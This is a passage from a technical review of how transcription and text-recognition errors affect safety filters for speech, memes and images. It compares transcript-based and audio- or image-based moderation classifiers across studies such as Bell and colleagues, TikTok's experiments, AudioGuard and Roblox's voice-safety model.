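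*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining a small part of the decoder cut hallucinations on non-speech sounds by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper trained to write down every word, produced no harmful hallucinations on the interview clips from *Careless Whisper*. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of the clips, which its developers fixed by deleting words with implausibly short durations.

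Two of the 2026 methods adjust the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. Aparin and colleagues reduced their model's hallucination rate from 87% to 27% this way. Transcription got only slightly worse in English, but on one set of Chinese recordings the share of wrong characters rose from 9% to 60%, which a company testing only in English would have missed.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cut the average rate across three sizes of Whisper from 31% to 2.4% by applying their adjustment to every recording. Applying it only to recordings that Whisper had already rated as likely to contain no speech cut the rate to 3.7% and discarded less real speech. This version still rejected 0.4% to 10% of genuine speech clips, depending on the model and the recordings. They suggest keeping uncertain segments and marking them for another transcription or human review. That seems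 especially sensible for moderation, because a discarded clip might contain a threat.

### Who bears the errors

Speech recognition makes more errors on some speakers than on others. Mei and colleagues compared six commercial services on interviews with people with and without aphasia. Every service made more errors on the speakers with aphasia. The best service had a word error rate of 12% for them and 6% for those without, and the worst had 17% and 9%.

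Error rates varied widely around these averages. Across the services, the WER was 11.7% for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form that mainly affects word-finding, and 30.5% for those with global aphasia, the most severe form. African American speakers also had a WER about five percentage points higher than white speakers when aphasia, age, education and recording conditions were held constant.

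Hallucinations were spread even more unevenly. Of the 56 that Mei and colleagues confirmed, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia, who supplied about 70% of the recordings. *Careless Whisper* found a smaller gap, with hallucinations in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the comparison group. Long pauses are a likely cause. Clips from speakers with aphasia contained no voice for an average of 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the comparison group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people, people with other speech disorders and non-native speakers could face the same problem if they pause more, but they did not test those groups.

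Accent and dialect affect ordinary speech recognition errors, and researchers are still working out which dialect features cause them. For instance, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) examined the dropping of consonants at the ends of words and the pronunciation of "-ing" as "-in".

Speech recognisers are particularly bad at names, which matters because a street name can make a vague threat specific. In Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), 78 people with 13 first languages read out street names, and 15 recognisers got an average of 39% of the names wrong. Accuracy was 18% lower for people whose main language wasn't English. This is a company's own research on a deliberately difficult task.

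The differences between languages are even larger. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on a small sample of recordings in each of 58 languages and measured the share of wrong characters, since some languages don't put spaces between words. The typical language had an error rate of 7.5%, but the mean was 30.5% because error rates were extremely high in a few languages. The rate was 15% or more in 23 languages. All eleven newer systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* also made errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic.

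A good English score doesn't guarantee good performance in other languages. One Malaysian version of Whisper matched the original in English, with a word error rate of 3.5%, but its character error rate in the typical language was 105%, meaning it made more errors than there were characters to transcribe.

These differences could make a filter raise more false alarms for people who pause often, because the recogniser invents text, and miss more threats in poorly recognised languages. Koenecke and colleagues warn that invented violent speech could lead an automated system to reject a job applicant with aphasia.

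None of these studies of speakers and languages put a safety filter behind the recogniser, so they do not show how much the filter's FPR or FNR differs between groups. Bell and colleagues compared toxicity classifiers on automatic and corrected transcripts, but they studied bias against the groups being talked about, not against groups of speakers. The WER gaps don't reveal differences in FPR or FNR either, because they don't show which words the recogniser got wrong.

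## Is it better to improve the transcript or to let the filter hear the sound?

An operator who is unhappy with a transcript-based filter has two main options. One is to use a better recogniser or a text classifier that copes better with recognition errors. The other is to use an audio-based filter, which takes the recording as input. Studies comparing the two disagree, largely because they tested different kinds of speech, some harmful because of the words and some because of the voice.

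### Correcting the transcripts by hand

Bell and colleagues tested how much improving the transcript can help by removing all of the recogniser's errors. They took 1,954 English and Spanish clips, each two to eight seconds long, from MuTox, a public collection of speech with toxicity labels and automatic transcripts. Three annotators for each language listened to the clips and decided which were toxic. They also noted any mention of a social group, such as women or Muslims, and corrected the 21% of transcripts that contained errors.

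The study compared four classifiers.

| Classifier | Type | Training data | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | Word list | None | Transcript |
| Detoxify | Neural network | Written comments | Transcript |
| MuTox-ASR | Neural network | Text and speech | Transcript |
| MuTox | Neural network | Text and speech | Transcript and sound |

Bell and colleagues matched the classifiers' precision on a separate group of clips.

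Correcting the transcripts slightly raised the F1 scores of the three transcript-based classifiers but had almost no effect on their false positive rate (FPR) for clips that mention a social group. The main source of these false alarms was therefore the text classifiers, probably because they treated the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. One harmless clip that mentions a group is a remark in Spanish that a man was very bad and killed many Jews.

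Letting the filter hear the sound made more difference than improving the transcript. MuTox-ASR, which reads a transcript, and MuTox, which hears the audio, both learned from text and speech. MuTox-ASR had a high false positive rate, meaning it flagged many harmless clips, and the rate rose when a clip mentioned a group. MuTox had a low rate that fell further for clips mentioning a group, and it flagged none of the harmless clips that mentioned Muslims.

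However, Detoxify received only text and also had a low FPR, which was even lower on group mentions. Like MuTox, it flagged none of the 48 clips that the annotators could not classify. A better text classifier may therefore prevent many of the same false alarms without access to the sound.

MuTox also had the lowest F1 score of the four. Its precision was markedly higher than MuTox-ASR's, so its lower F1 score means it missed more toxic clips than MuTox-ASR did. The equal precision on the tuning clips evidently did not carry over to the test clips, so part of MuTox's advantage on false alarms may come from a stricter threshold.

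Bell and colleagues call their comparison exploratory and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Their annotators' first judgements of toxicity were unanimous for only 66% of the clips, so the labels treated as correct are partly a matter of opinion. Recognisers handle English and Spanish well, so better transcripts might help more in languages with higher error rates.

### Preparing for recognition errors

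An operator can also keep the recogniser and train the text classifier on transcripts of synthetic speech, as Kang and colleagues did for their filter, AudioGuard. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on the main speech clips in their benchmark, and from 93.2% to 95.9% on clips made with the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs. On average, the method removed more than a third of the mistakes.

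The test clips were mostly synthetic speech too, so their transcripts probably contained much the same errors as the training text. An, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on human voices in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* and found no benefit. Ten volunteers read out 300 sentences from a collection of online posts labelled for hate speech. A text classifier trained on correct text judged 77.0% of the transcripts correctly, while one trained on transcripts of synthetic speech managed 74.7%. An and colleagues suspect that the second classifier had adapted too closely to errors in the synthetic speech. The gap is only about seven recordings and could be chance, but the result is a reason to test the method on real speech before relying on it.

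The same study gives direct evidence that recognisers do worse on hateful words. Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 17.5% on the human recordings overall, but 30.3% on the words annotators had marked as hateful. In one recording, it transcribed an ethnic slur as "cake".

This suggests training the recogniser on such words. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* reports that fine-tuning a recogniser on hate speech improved the results of both classifiers tested with it.

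In the experiment by An and colleagues, classifying transcripts was more accurate than classifying audio, even though so many hateful words were transcribed wrongly. The audio-based classifier was right on 71.4% of the human recordings. However, the design favoured text, because the sentences and their labels came from written posts, which volunteers read aloud in quiet rooms. Their voices probably added little evidence beyond the words.

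The audio-based classifier was better than the two transcript-based versions at finding where in a recording the hate speech occurred. The stretch it marked overlapped with the correct one by 19.6%, compared with 14.2% and 16.0% for the other two. All three figures are low, but a moderator reviewing a long recording might still find the marked stretches useful.

### Two experiments at TikTok

The largest comparison uses real videos and live streams. Ye and colleagues started with a moderation model that received a speech recogniser's transcript and contextual information about each item, then replaced the transcript with the sound and kept the contextual information. The test items came from three months of traffic in more than 100 languages, and at least three people labelled each one.

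They tested the sound both with the main language and vision model unchanged and with the whole model adapted to the moderation task. The table gives the PR-AUC scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | About 45,500 | About 117,400 |
| Share in violation | 12% | 8% |
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402 to 0.495) | 0.559 (0.520 to 0.599) |
| Sound, main model unchanged | 0.488 (0.442 to 0.534) | 0.562 (0.525 to 0.602) |
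| Sound, whole model adapted | 0.554 (0.509 to 0.599) | 0.580 (0.542 to 0.619) |

A filter that guessed at random would score about 0.12 on sexual content and 0.08 on violence. The intervals for the transcript and the fully adapted sound model do not overlap for sexual content, so that improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but they mostly overlap for violence. Overlap doesn't prove there was no improvement, and Ye and colleagues note that a proper test would need intervals for the difference itself.

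The gain came partly from sound and partly from adapting the whole model. On sexual content, replacing the transcript with sound added 0.041, and adapting the whole model added another 0.066. On violence, the two steps added 0.003 and 0.018. The results do not include matching versions of the transcript-based model with and without full adaptation, so it is unclear how much adaptation would have helped that model.

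Even the first step could have more than one cause, because the sound contains tone and background noise as well as any words that the recogniser got wrong. Ye and colleagues say their experiment does not separate the effect of losing the sound from the effects of transcription errors or adaptation to the policy.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues compared two versions of an audio model with the same design, starting point and training budget. One was trained more on transcription, and the other more on answering questions about recordings and on tasks that involve other sounds.

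| | More transcription | More reasoning about sound |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, 18 languages | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Error rate, clear English audiobooks | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| PR-AUC, sexual content | 0.459 | 0.565 |
| PR-AUC, violence | 0.517 | 0.580 |

The version that transcribed speech more accurately was worse at moderation. This result is about how to divide a fixed amount of training, and it was reported without confidence intervals. It does not show that a better recogniser harms a transcript-based filter, because neither version passed a transcript to a separate classifier.

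The trade-off is also not inevitable. Ye and colleagues also trained a model to take the spoken start of a sentence and generate the rest as text. Its error rate across languages fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, and its score on a test of speech understanding rose from 19.0% to 41.0%.

A model that receives the sound may still not use it in its answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech models with pipelines that joined a recogniser to the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The models retained information about tone internally but did not use it, which the paper attributes to their training. The pipelines performed better in background noise. These were not safety tests, but the results may help explain why adapting the whole model mattered so much at TikTok.

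### Harm that is only in the voice

A transcript-based filter is weakest when the words are harmless but the tone is toxic. Ba, Yi and colleagues assembled 32,561 English clips for *Beyond Content* (2026), of which 6,728 are toxic only because of how the speaker sounds. They trained an audio-based classifier, ToxiAlert, on part of the collection and compared it with general models that accept audio. The table shows how many of the tone-only clips each model classified correctly.

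| Category | ToxiAlert | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 92% | 62% | 31% |
| Horror | 98% | 63% | 11% |
| Sexual content | 98% | 23% | 11% |

The advantage was much smaller when the harm was in the words. On sexual content of that kind, ToxiAlert was right 55% of the time and Gemini 53%. The large gaps in the table therefore come mainly from cases where the harm was in the tone.

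These results may also overstate how well ToxiAlert would work elsewhere. More than a third of the collection is synthetic speech, which Ba and colleagues made by having GPT-4o write harmless sentences and a voice generator read them in the style of characters likely to sound menacing or suggestive. ToxiAlert learned from similar clips, so it may partly have learned to recognise those character voices.

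Ba and colleagues then tested a simpler version of ToxiAlert, which only separated toxic from safe speech, on the older DeToxy recordings. It caught 81% of the toxic clips, compared with 49% for GPT-4o Audio. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on toxic and safe clips, was only slightly higher, at 72% compared with 69%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 36% of safe clips, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o Audio.

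The study has no ordinary transcript-based filter for comparison, although one would have little to go on in the tone-only clips.

### Running a sound classifier beside a transcript classifier

An operator can use both the transcript and the sound, as Kang and colleagues designed AudioGuard to do. Its SoundGuard component scores the recording for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire or screams. At the same time, Whisper large-v3 transcribes the speech, and a text classifier called TextGuard checks the transcript for fifteen kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and misinformation.

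The operator then writes rules that combine the scores. Each rule lists the scores that matter and a threshold for each of them:

rule applies if every listed sound score ≥ its threshold and every listed content score ≥ its threshold

One rule might cover sexual content in a child's voice. If both thresholds are 0.5, the rule applies to a clip that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.7 for sexual content, but not to one that scores 0.8 and 0.4. A rule can also use a single score, such as the score for gunfire. The product checks the rules in order of priority to decide whether to allow the clip, block it or send it to a reviewer.

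Requiring both scores to be high avoids flagging every child who speaks, but the filter then misses a clip if either detector fails. Suppose SoundGuard detects 90% of children's voices and TextGuard detects 90% of sexual content. If their mistakes are unrelated, the combined rule catches only 81% of the clips that contain both.

Thresholds have a large effect. Kang and colleagues tried five settings, applying the same threshold to every score.

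| Threshold | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

The main results use 0.5, the best of the five settings on that same benchmark. An operator with different recordings might need another value.

AudioGuard also lost some accuracy in noise. When Kang and colleagues mixed background sounds into the main speech clips, its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. This was a larger drop than for Gemini 3 (35.7% to 35.5%) or GPT-Audio, an OpenAI model (28.9% to 27.4%), but AudioGuard remained far more accurate than both.

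### What AudioGuard's lead consists of

These scores come from AudioSafetyBench, which Kang and colleagues built. They collected safety policies from more than 20 services, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord, and turned them into a list of audio risks. They used language models to write sentences matching those risks and voice generators to speak them, sometimes in a child's voice or a clone of a public figure's. They also collected harmful sound effects and added harmless clips with alarming words or sounds, such as sirens in films.

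The English benchmark has 13,535 clips. Its test of spoken content contains 4,275 unsafe clips and as many harmless ones. Three people checked the clips, and Kang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels clear but removes the kind of disputed speech that made up a third of the collection Bell and colleagues studied.

AudioGuard answered correctly on 83.2% of the main speech clips, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about both the speaker and the content.

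| What the model had to get right | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and content | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Speaker only | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Content only | 93.6% | 93.4% | 84.6% |

AudioGuard and Gemini 3 were practically tied on content alone. Almost all of AudioGuard's lead comes from identifying the speaker, which the test made hard for the general models. They were instructed to name any celebrity, and the scoring required an exact match, so a misspelt name or a refusal to identify a real person by voice would count as a mistake. SoundGuard had been trained to choose from a fixed list of public figures. To apply many safety policies, a filter would only need to detect that a voice belonged to a child or had been cloned.

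The combined scores also look unreliable. They are identical to the speaker scores for all six models in the study, which would mean no model ever got the speaker right and the content wrong. This is hard to believe of Audio Flamingo 3, which judged the content correctly only 52.3% of the time. On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard's combined score is 89.0% and its speaker score is 79.0%, which should be impossible because the combined score requires getting both the speaker and the content right.

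If mistakes about the speaker and mistakes about the content were unrelated, the combined scores on the main speech clips would be about 78% for AudioGuard and 33% for Gemini 3. AudioGuard would still have a large lead on this task.

The tie on content is more relevant to the choice between text and sound. TextGuard, the part of AudioGuard that judges content from a transcript, did as well as Gemini 3, a large audio model that received the recording. It did so even though Kang and colleagues had kept only unsafe clips that off-the-shelf transcript moderation had missed. For most of these clips, the transcript evidently contained enough evidence for a better-trained text classifier. However, TextGuard had the advantage of training on the same list of risks that the benchmark uses.

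Filters still need the sound itself to classify recordings without speech. AudioGuard classified 87.6% of these recordings correctly. The study gives two figures for Gemini 3, 57.3% and 74.9%, both lower than AudioGuard's.

### An audio-based filter that learned from transcripts

Roblox, an online gaming platform, runs an audio-based filter on its players' voice chat. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that the company started with almost no labelled recordings. It cut voice chat into short pieces, transcribed them with an openly available speech recogniser and ran its existing text filter on the transcripts. It then used the filter's labels to train a small model that takes only sound as input.

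Roblox chose an audio-based filter to save time and computing power, not because it had found transcripts less accurate. It could have used the recogniser and text filter on live conversations, but considered that too slow and expensive at its scale. It describes the small audio model as equally accurate and much faster. The most compact version needed 50 milliseconds to process each second of sound.

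Training the new filter on labels made from transcripts can pass on the recogniser's mistakes. If the recogniser turns a threat into an innocent sentence, the recording is labelled as safe speech. The same happens when the threat is only in the speaker's tone. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that labels made from transcripts miss some nuances of voice chat. For the model's second version, the company added a later stage of training on recordings labelled by people.

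The third version, described in Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), was trained on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people. At a false positive rate of 1%, English recall rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second and 67.9% in the third. The model and its training set also grew, so it is impossible to tell how much the human labels contributed.

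Recall still varies widely between the 30 supported languages. Roblox's documentation lists these results for the third version, all at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% |
| Greek | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% |

The filter misses about a third of the violations in English and 70% in Czech, so avoiding transcription has not made it equally effective across languages. Transcript-based filters have the same problem. TextGuard, which was trained only on English, had an F1 score of 0.86 in English and 0.56 in Hindi.

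The precision figures are harder to compare because the share of clips containing violations differed between test sets. Judging by those figures, it was about 3% for English and about 20% for Polish, which explains much of the difference in precision between those two languages.

Even without a transcript, the filter seems to depend heavily on words. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, tested a related Roblox model on 493 hours of human-labelled English voice chat. Its average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, was 0.94 for profanity but only 0.37 for bullying and 0.35 for dating and sexting. Particular words often reveal profanity, while bullying depends more on what the whole sentence means.

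Liu and colleagues then trained the model to make its internal representation of each recording more similar to a text model's representation of the transcript. This raised the filter's average score across four kinds of harm from 0.58 to 0.63, and its score for racism from 0.66 to 0.77. The finished filter still needed only sound as input.

### Speed, evidence and changes of policy

How much time an operator saves by avoiding transcripts depends on whether the product needs them anyway. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a small speech recogniser takes 180 to 220 milliseconds and a text classifier another 50 to 100. The paper's own audio-based filter takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor. But if a voice assistant already transcribes every request, a transcript-based filter adds only the classifier's 50 to 100 milliseconds.

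Ranjan and colleagues work for a company that develops the filter, and they did not compare its accuracy with that of a transcript-based filter. They tested it on studio recordings by actors. Four of the seven harmful clips it missed had significant background noise.

In voice chat between players, nobody otherwise needs a transcript, so running a recogniser for the filter adds processing. That extra processing adds up at Roblox, where the system handles 10,000 requests per second at peak. Filtering the audio directly can also be slow. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds per clip and AudioGuard took 1.4, although only the Gemini figure included the time to send data over the internet.

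Transcripts are easier to inspect. A reviewer can see which words probably caused a flag, and an operator can search old transcripts when a new slur appears. A score from an audio-based filter doesn't show which words led to it. *Voice Toxicity Detection Using Multi-task Learning* (Nandwana, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy, a Roblox model that also writes out toxic keywords but not the rest of the speech.

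A transcript can mislead reviewers because the recogniser may have invented the offending word, so they should also be able to play the recording. When annotators working with Bell and colleagues discussed difficult clips, considering the original audio made many of the clips clearer.

Changing a policy is usually easier with a text-based filter. An operator can add a word to a list or retrain the classifier on newly written examples, while an audio-based filter may need new labelled recordings. Roblox found that changes to its voice policy made old labels obsolete. It gave its model a separate output for the old policy so the rest of the model could still learn from the older recordings. AudioGuard's rules are easier to change because an operator can adjust a threshold or combine existing scores differently without retraining.

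Letting the filter hear the sound may help most with speakers whom recognisers transcribe poorly. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) found that systems for classifying requests and topics worked best with text for standard German, but tended to work better with sound for German dialects. Nobody has shown that this holds for safety filters, but it is a good reason to test both text and sound filters on speakers with strong accents or dialects.

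For a product that already transcribes speech, a better text classifier is probably the best place to start. It is cheap to run, and results from Bell and colleagues and from AudioGuard suggest that the classifier is often a bigger weakness than the transcript. Improving the recogniser makes most sense when it often loses slurs or other words that the filter's decision depends on, or when its overall error rate is high.

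Sound is worth adding to a filter's input when a policy covers screams, sexual noises, children's voices or a threatening tone. TikTok's results suggest that it will help more with sexual content than with violence. Because transcription is expensive, a busy voice chat service has good reason to start with an audio-based filter, but it should have people label some of the training recordings by listening to them.

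The size of the gain is still uncertain. None of these studies trained a transcript-based filter and an audio-based filter equally well for the same policy, then compared how many violations each missed in live traffic at the same false positive rate.

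## What happens when the filter reads text taken from images?

A text recogniser has to find the words in an image before it can read them, because they can be anywhere and at any size or angle. It then has to work out their order, whereas a speech recogniser receives words in the order they were spoken.

### Finding, reading and ordering the words

A typical text recogniser first marks the regions of the image that seem to contain text. It then converts the shapes in each region into characters and joins the characters into lines and sentences.

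A filter must first extract the text from an image, and it may miss words that are small, blurred or slanted. In *Hate Me Not*, Rajput, Rai and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for Indian political memes, which are captioned pictures shared online. They enlarged small text, straightened tilted images and converted the images to black and white before extracting the words. The text recogniser still made mistakes on very small or slightly blurred text, and often on vertical and diagonal captions.

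Text recognition can also pick up marks that aren't part of the message. In *RoMemes* (2024), a collection of Romanian memes, many of the errors were lines of random characters between the real lines. Watermarks and logos can add stray letters too. In one example from *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (Anaissi, Akram and colleagues, 2025), the text of a harmless joke about marriage ends with "RD", possibly from a logo.

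In the second step, the recogniser confuses characters that look alike, especially in handwriting. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026), the drug name "Nitrofurantoin" came out as "Nitrofurantonin". Crowded images cause similar errors. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) describes diagram labels so small, slanted or partly covered that "x+1" became "x1".

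Misreadings are harder to spot in text that mixes languages. Many of the memes that Rajput and colleagues studied are in Hinglish, which often means Hindi written in Latin letters with no fixed spelling. The word for "tasty" can be "swad", "swaad" or "svaad", so software can't treat every unfamiliar word as a misreading.

The third step can put correctly read words in the wrong order. Suppose two posters hang side by side in a photograph. One says "I hate" with "Mondays" underneath, and the other says "Women" with "in science" underneath. A recogniser that reads straight across the image produces "I hate women Mondays in science". *Feels Bad Man* (2022) describes correcting badly ordered text by hand when extracting captions from 4chan memes, and restoring slang that the recogniser had failed to capture fully.

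### Which errors hide harm and which invent it

Text that the recogniser overlooks mostly causes the filter to miss harmful content. If the recogniser doesn't find a threat written up the side of a photograph, a filter that receives only the recognised text can't flag it.

A misread character also tends to cause a miss, but how often depends on the filter. A handwritten "knife" might come out as "kmfe", because "ni" looks like "m". A language model may still work out the word from the rest of the sentence, but a list of banned words would not match it. One of the prescription reader's safety checks also needed a drug name to match the recognised text exactly, so it rejected correct names that the recogniser had misspelt. A looser check would have accepted more of them, but it would also have let through more of the system's own mistakes. Similarly, looser matching against a word list would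 catch more misspelt slurs but flag more innocent words that resemble them.

Discarding uncertain text can also cause misses. The prescription reader rejected photographs when its confidence in the recognised text was too low. It found 20 of 45 handwritten entries with this rule and 41 without it. The rule was meant to prevent garbled text from being read as the wrong medication. A safety filter that ignores low-confidence words similarly avoids some false alarms but may discard a hard-to-read threat.

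Junk text is more likely to cause false alarms. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) tested filters that find private information in screenshots of shopping sites. On pages with little private information, the text recogniser misread footers and company names, and the language model that received its output flagged the misread text as sensitive. The model had been instructed to include anything doubtful, which encouraged these false alarms.

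Zhao also put three recognisers in front of the same language model.

| Recogniser | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 78.7% | 31.0% |
| EasyOCR | 67.6% | 30.7% |
| Tesseract | 49.8% | 48.6% |

With Tesseract, the filter missed about half of the private items, and about half of its flags were wrong. With PaddleOCR, it missed 69%, but only about a fifth of its flags were wrong. Changing the recogniser may therefore change the balance between misses and false alarms, even if the classifier stays the same. The filter also had to mark the right area of the screen, so not all of these mistakes are reading errors. Zhao considers the difficulty of matching single words to whole fields a bigger limitation than the quality of the recogniser.

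Errors in order can cause either kind of mistake. They can break up an insult or, as with the posters, create one.

Most research on how recognition errors affect later steps covers tasks other than safety filtering. *Revise* (2026), which presents a method for repairing recognised text, sorts errors by whether they affect characters, words or the structure of the text. It focuses on tasks such as searching documents and finding names in them. The geometry study measured whether a system solved the problem correctly. Both help indicate the kinds of errors a filter will receive, but neither measures safety decisions.

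### Memes with and without clean captions

Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge, released in 2020, became the standard test for this kind of filter. Its creators made the memes by pairing text with images and supplied each caption as clean text, so researchers could build a classifier without running a text recogniser.

In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested such classifiers on memes from Pinterest. They gathered 2,840 memes with search terms such as "sexist memes" and "wholesome memes", and used the search terms as labels. They compared classifiers on three samples: Facebook memes with the supplied captions, the same memes with text extracted by Tesseract, and Pinterest memes with text extracted the same way. In each sample, 37% of the memes were labelled hateful. The table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers.

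| Classifier | Facebook, clean text | Facebook, extracted text | Pinterest, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (image and text) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT (image and text) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid (image only) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP with a trained classifier (image only) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

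Late Fusion's score fell by 0.122 between the first sample and the last. Less than a quarter of the drop, 0.028, came from replacing the clean captions with extracted text on the same memes. The remaining 0.094 has several possible causes. The search terms are unreliable labels, Pinterest has more screenshots and pictures that contain only text, and its captions may be harder to extract. For the text-only classifier, text recognition accounts for the whole drop.

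These classifiers were weak. A filter that flagged every meme would score about 0.54 on this mix, and only the CLIP-based filter in the last row beat that score on all three samples.

Kirk and colleagues found that tuning image preparation for one collection could make text extraction worse on another. They scored extraction by how similar the extracted words were to the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. EasyOCR scored 0.67 on Pinterest memes when they tuned the preparation for Pinterest, but only 0.30 when they tuned it for Facebook. A recogniser that performs well on one site's images may need new settings for another's.

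Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, ran three text recognisers on memes about COVID-19 and US politics. The word error rates (WERs) were 52% for PaddleOCR, 55% for EasyOCR and 81% for Tesseract, far higher than for most of the speech recognisers described earlier.

The paper then replaced the clean captions of the COVID-19 memes with text extracted by PaddleOCR. The classifiers had to sort the memes into very harmful, somewhat harmful and harmless. The F1 score of MOMENTA, an established meme classifier, fell from 52.1 to 40.8. The score of the paper's own classifier fell only from 54.2 to 50.0, because it processes the picture and the text separately and can still classify a meme if one is missing.

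Their classifier scored 51.1 without any text, slightly better than with PaddleOCR's text. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that the faulty captions did not help this classifier. MOMENTA relied on the captions much more, and its score fell to 16.6 without text.

Nobody in these studies traced individual wrong verdicts to particular recognition errors and counted them. Rajput and colleagues come closest by listing text recognition first among the likely reasons for their classifier's mistakes, but they give no figures.

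A recognition error doesn't always change the filter's decision. In one example from Anaissi and colleagues, the recogniser ran several words together and produced "MYPLACEISINTHE KITCHEN". Their filter still correctly labelled the meme, an attack on feminism, as hateful.

Meme collections can also hide text recognition errors. *Feels Bad Man* corrected the text so that these errors would not distort its results. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) lost some memes when PaddleOCR failed to run properly, and deliberately removed those in which it found no text. These choices make sense for studying how well a model understands memes, but a filter on a real service also receives images that the recogniser can't read, so it may perform worse than a benchmark suggests.

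None of these studies isolates the effect of text recognition on a safety filter's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). That would require running the same filter on correct and extracted text from the same images, and reporting both rates for each version. Kirk and colleagues ran a filter on both versions, as did Breiteneder and colleagues, but both teams reported only F1.

### Filters that take the picture itself

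A filter can avoid separate text recognition by taking the image as input, much as an audio-based filter can avoid a transcript. It must then read the words in the image, and models differ greatly in how well they do this.

The earliest results were hard to interpret. In *Hate Speech in Pixels* (Oriol Sabat, Canton Ferrer and Giro-i-Nieto, 2019), a classifier that used only the picture was right on 83.0% of memes, compared with 76.1% for one that used only the extracted text and 83.3% for one that used both. But the hateful and harmless memes came from different sources and often had different layouts, so the image classifier may have learned to recognise a style of meme. The researchers also suspected that heavy image compression had damaged the extracted text.

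Later comparisons differ on whether the picture or the text is more useful. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the internet, did much better with the picture alone than with the text alone. This is probably because CLIP had learned to read some of the words in images. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports the opposite for ArMeme, a collection of Arabic memes labelled for propaganda. Text-only classifiers averaged a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.482, compared with 0.267 for image-only ones. The image-only classifiers included BEiT and ConvNeXt, which don't normally learn from captions and so have less opportunity to learn to read.

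A filter that accepts images may also have a narrower purpose than its name suggests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety filter from Meta, checks conversations that include pictures. *OmniGuard* (2025) tested it on pictures alone, and it labelled every one safe, giving a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%. The developers of Google's image filter, ShieldGemma 2, say that harm arising from a combination of picture and text is outside its scope.

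In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) compared their own company's product, which extracts text from images, with two filters that take the images directly. KidsNanny first screens the image with an image classifier and an object detector. It then passes the recognised text and the names of the detected objects to a language model that never receives the image.

The filters were tested on the sexual content category of UnsafeBench, a public set of test images. For 44 of these images, the verdict depended mainly on the words in the image. The reported precision and recall imply the following results for those 44 images.

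| Filter | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, with text recognition | 0 of 25 (0%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 0.12 seconds |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 14 of 19 (74%) | 1.1 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 11 of 25 (44%) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 4.1 seconds |

KidsNanny caught all 25 unsafe images but also flagged more than 40% of the safe ones. The sample is very small, so a filter that misses 10% of unsafe images would have about a 7% chance of catching all 25. Because the three systems differ in their models and training, the comparison doesn't show how much text recognition contributed.

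The results for ShieldGemma 2 also contradict each other. Its reported recall figures imply that it missed about 44 unsafe images in the full set of 1,054, but 93 in a subset of 257 images that contain both text and other visual content. Its figures in the table may therefore be unreliable too.

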